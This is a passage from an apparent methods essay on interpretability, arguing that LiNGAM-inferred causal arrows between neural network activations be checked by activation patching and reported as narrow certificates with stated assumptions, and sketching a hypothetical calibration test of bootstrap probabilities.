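| Counterfactual | On this prompt, y would have been lower if h1 had been 0 | The same prompt, run again with h1 set to 0 |

LiNGAM relies on assumptions to infer the effects of interventions from associations, so a certificate based on LiNGAM alone is only as good as the argument for those assumptions.

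Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for claims about a named activation on a named prompt, because we can rerun the prompt on a deterministic network with that activation changed. Their warning applies better to claims about concepts, such as what a model would have done had it not recognised a request as harmful. Testing such a claim requires knowing which change to the activations corresponds to the concept.

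Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of 53.5 percent (95 percent interval about 44 to 63) could suggest a stronger kind of claim than the method supported. A typical example is calling something "the circuit" after showing only that patching it has an effect. A language model made most of the initial judgments, and other models agreed with it only moderately about how strong the wording was. Reading conventional phrases more leniently reduced the figure to 47 percent. The study did not estimate how many findings were wrong.

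The certificate would also have to list its assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers rarely do. In an audit of ten papers, they found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed some of them. They also found none in a second audit, of 30 papers. Neither sample was random, but the first audit is better evidence despite being smaller, because the second audit's coders read only titles, abstracts and basic publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear.

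Intervening replaces LiNGAM's assumptions with others. Lin and Liu name three for activation patching: the chosen components account for every relevant pathway, the patch doesn't activate a normally dormant pathway, and the measured quantity reflects the behaviour of interest. Claiming an arrow from h1 to y doesn't require the first assumption unless the researcher also claims that h1 is the only cause. The second is a concern because, in an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that Lin and Liu describe, patching the expected direction changed the model's behaviour, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it.

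They ask authors to test each core assumption, show how the conclusion changes if that assumption fails, or say what finding would count against it. For a LiNGAM arrow, a fit test could meet part of this request, and patching could meet more of it.

The certificate should also specify the collection of inputs, how the researcher sampled from it, the replacement activation or noise level, and whether other units could change in response to the intervention.

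An error rate needs a definition. "95 percent" could mean the share of resamples in which LiNGAM returned the arrow, the coverage of an interval for one effect, or the chance that a whole list of arrows contains no mistake. The last depends on how many arrows the researcher tested, including any that went unreported.

A certificate might read: "When we overwrite h1 with its value from another randomly chosen news article and let all other units respond, y rises by an average of 0.50 for each increase of 1 in h1. The 95 percent interval, 0.46 to 0.54, comes from resampling 2,000 whole articles and is adjusted for the 40 effects we tested. We have not tested other kinds of text, and other units may have the same effect." This claim is narrower than "h1 causes y", and someone else could check it.

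### A calibration test for bootstrap probabilities

Patching could also show how far to trust LiNGAM's bootstrap probabilities in general. The following test and its numbers are hypothetical.

A researcher runs LiNGAM on the activations of several networks and selects 200 arrows between units in different layers, each with a bootstrap probability above 0.95. Before patching anything, the researcher decides to count an arrow as confirmed only if the effect has the predicted sign, exceeds a minimum size and has an interval that excludes zero. The minimum size matters because, in a network with a residual stream, a researcher with a large enough sample might detect a tiny effect of almost any unit on almost any later one.

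Suppose patching on new documents confirms 120 of the 200 arrows, or 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 53 to 67 percent. If an arrow's bootstrap probability were the chance that it is true, we would expect at least 190 of them to be true. The bootstrap probability can't be read as reliability because it measures only how consistently LiNGAM infers the arrow across resamples.

Several details would affect the interpretation:

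- The patching test makes mistakes too. If it confirmed 90 percent of true arrows and 5 percent of false ones, a confirmation rate of 60 percent would imply that about 65 percent of the arrows were true.
- Arrows from the same graph tend to be right or wrong together. If the 200 arrows came from ten graphs of 20 arrows each, with a correlation of 0.1 within each graph, the interval would widen to about 48 to 72 percent.
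- The rate needs a baseline. The researcher should also patch 200 pairs that are equally far apart in the network but have low bootstrap probabilities. If 110 of those had an effect too, the difference would be 5 points with an interval of about −5 to 15, and LiNGAM would have added little or nothing.

Repeating the test for arrows with bootstrap probabilities of around 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 would show whether the confirmation rate rises with the bootstrap probability. If it did, the researcher could publish a table converting bootstrap probabilities to confirmation rates, in which 0.95 might correspond to 60 percent. The table would apply only to similar networks, variables and texts.

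### Choosing which experiments to run

A method that is right 60 percent of the time can still save work. Suppose only 10 percent of candidate arrows are true. To find 30 true arrows, a researcher would need about 300 experiments if she tested candidates at random, but about 50 if she started with LiNGAM's strongest arrows.

How useful it is to screen pairs of features with LiNGAM before intervening depends on how much time and compute each experiment takes. A researcher who patches one feature can measure its effect on every later feature, so 1,000 sets of runs cover all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 features. For total effects inside a network, it may be simpler to skip LiNGAM and intervene on every feature.

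Screening is more valuable when each test requires training a model or rewriting thousands of stories, as it does for capability and concept graphs. It can also help when intervention isn't possible, such as when an outside researcher has a company's benchmark scores but not its models, though the arrows then remain hypotheses.

An arrow that patching refutes may also be informative. If h1 predicts y in every resample but overwriting h1 does not change y, the two probably share a source earlier in the network or in the text. The researcher can look for that source and patch it next.
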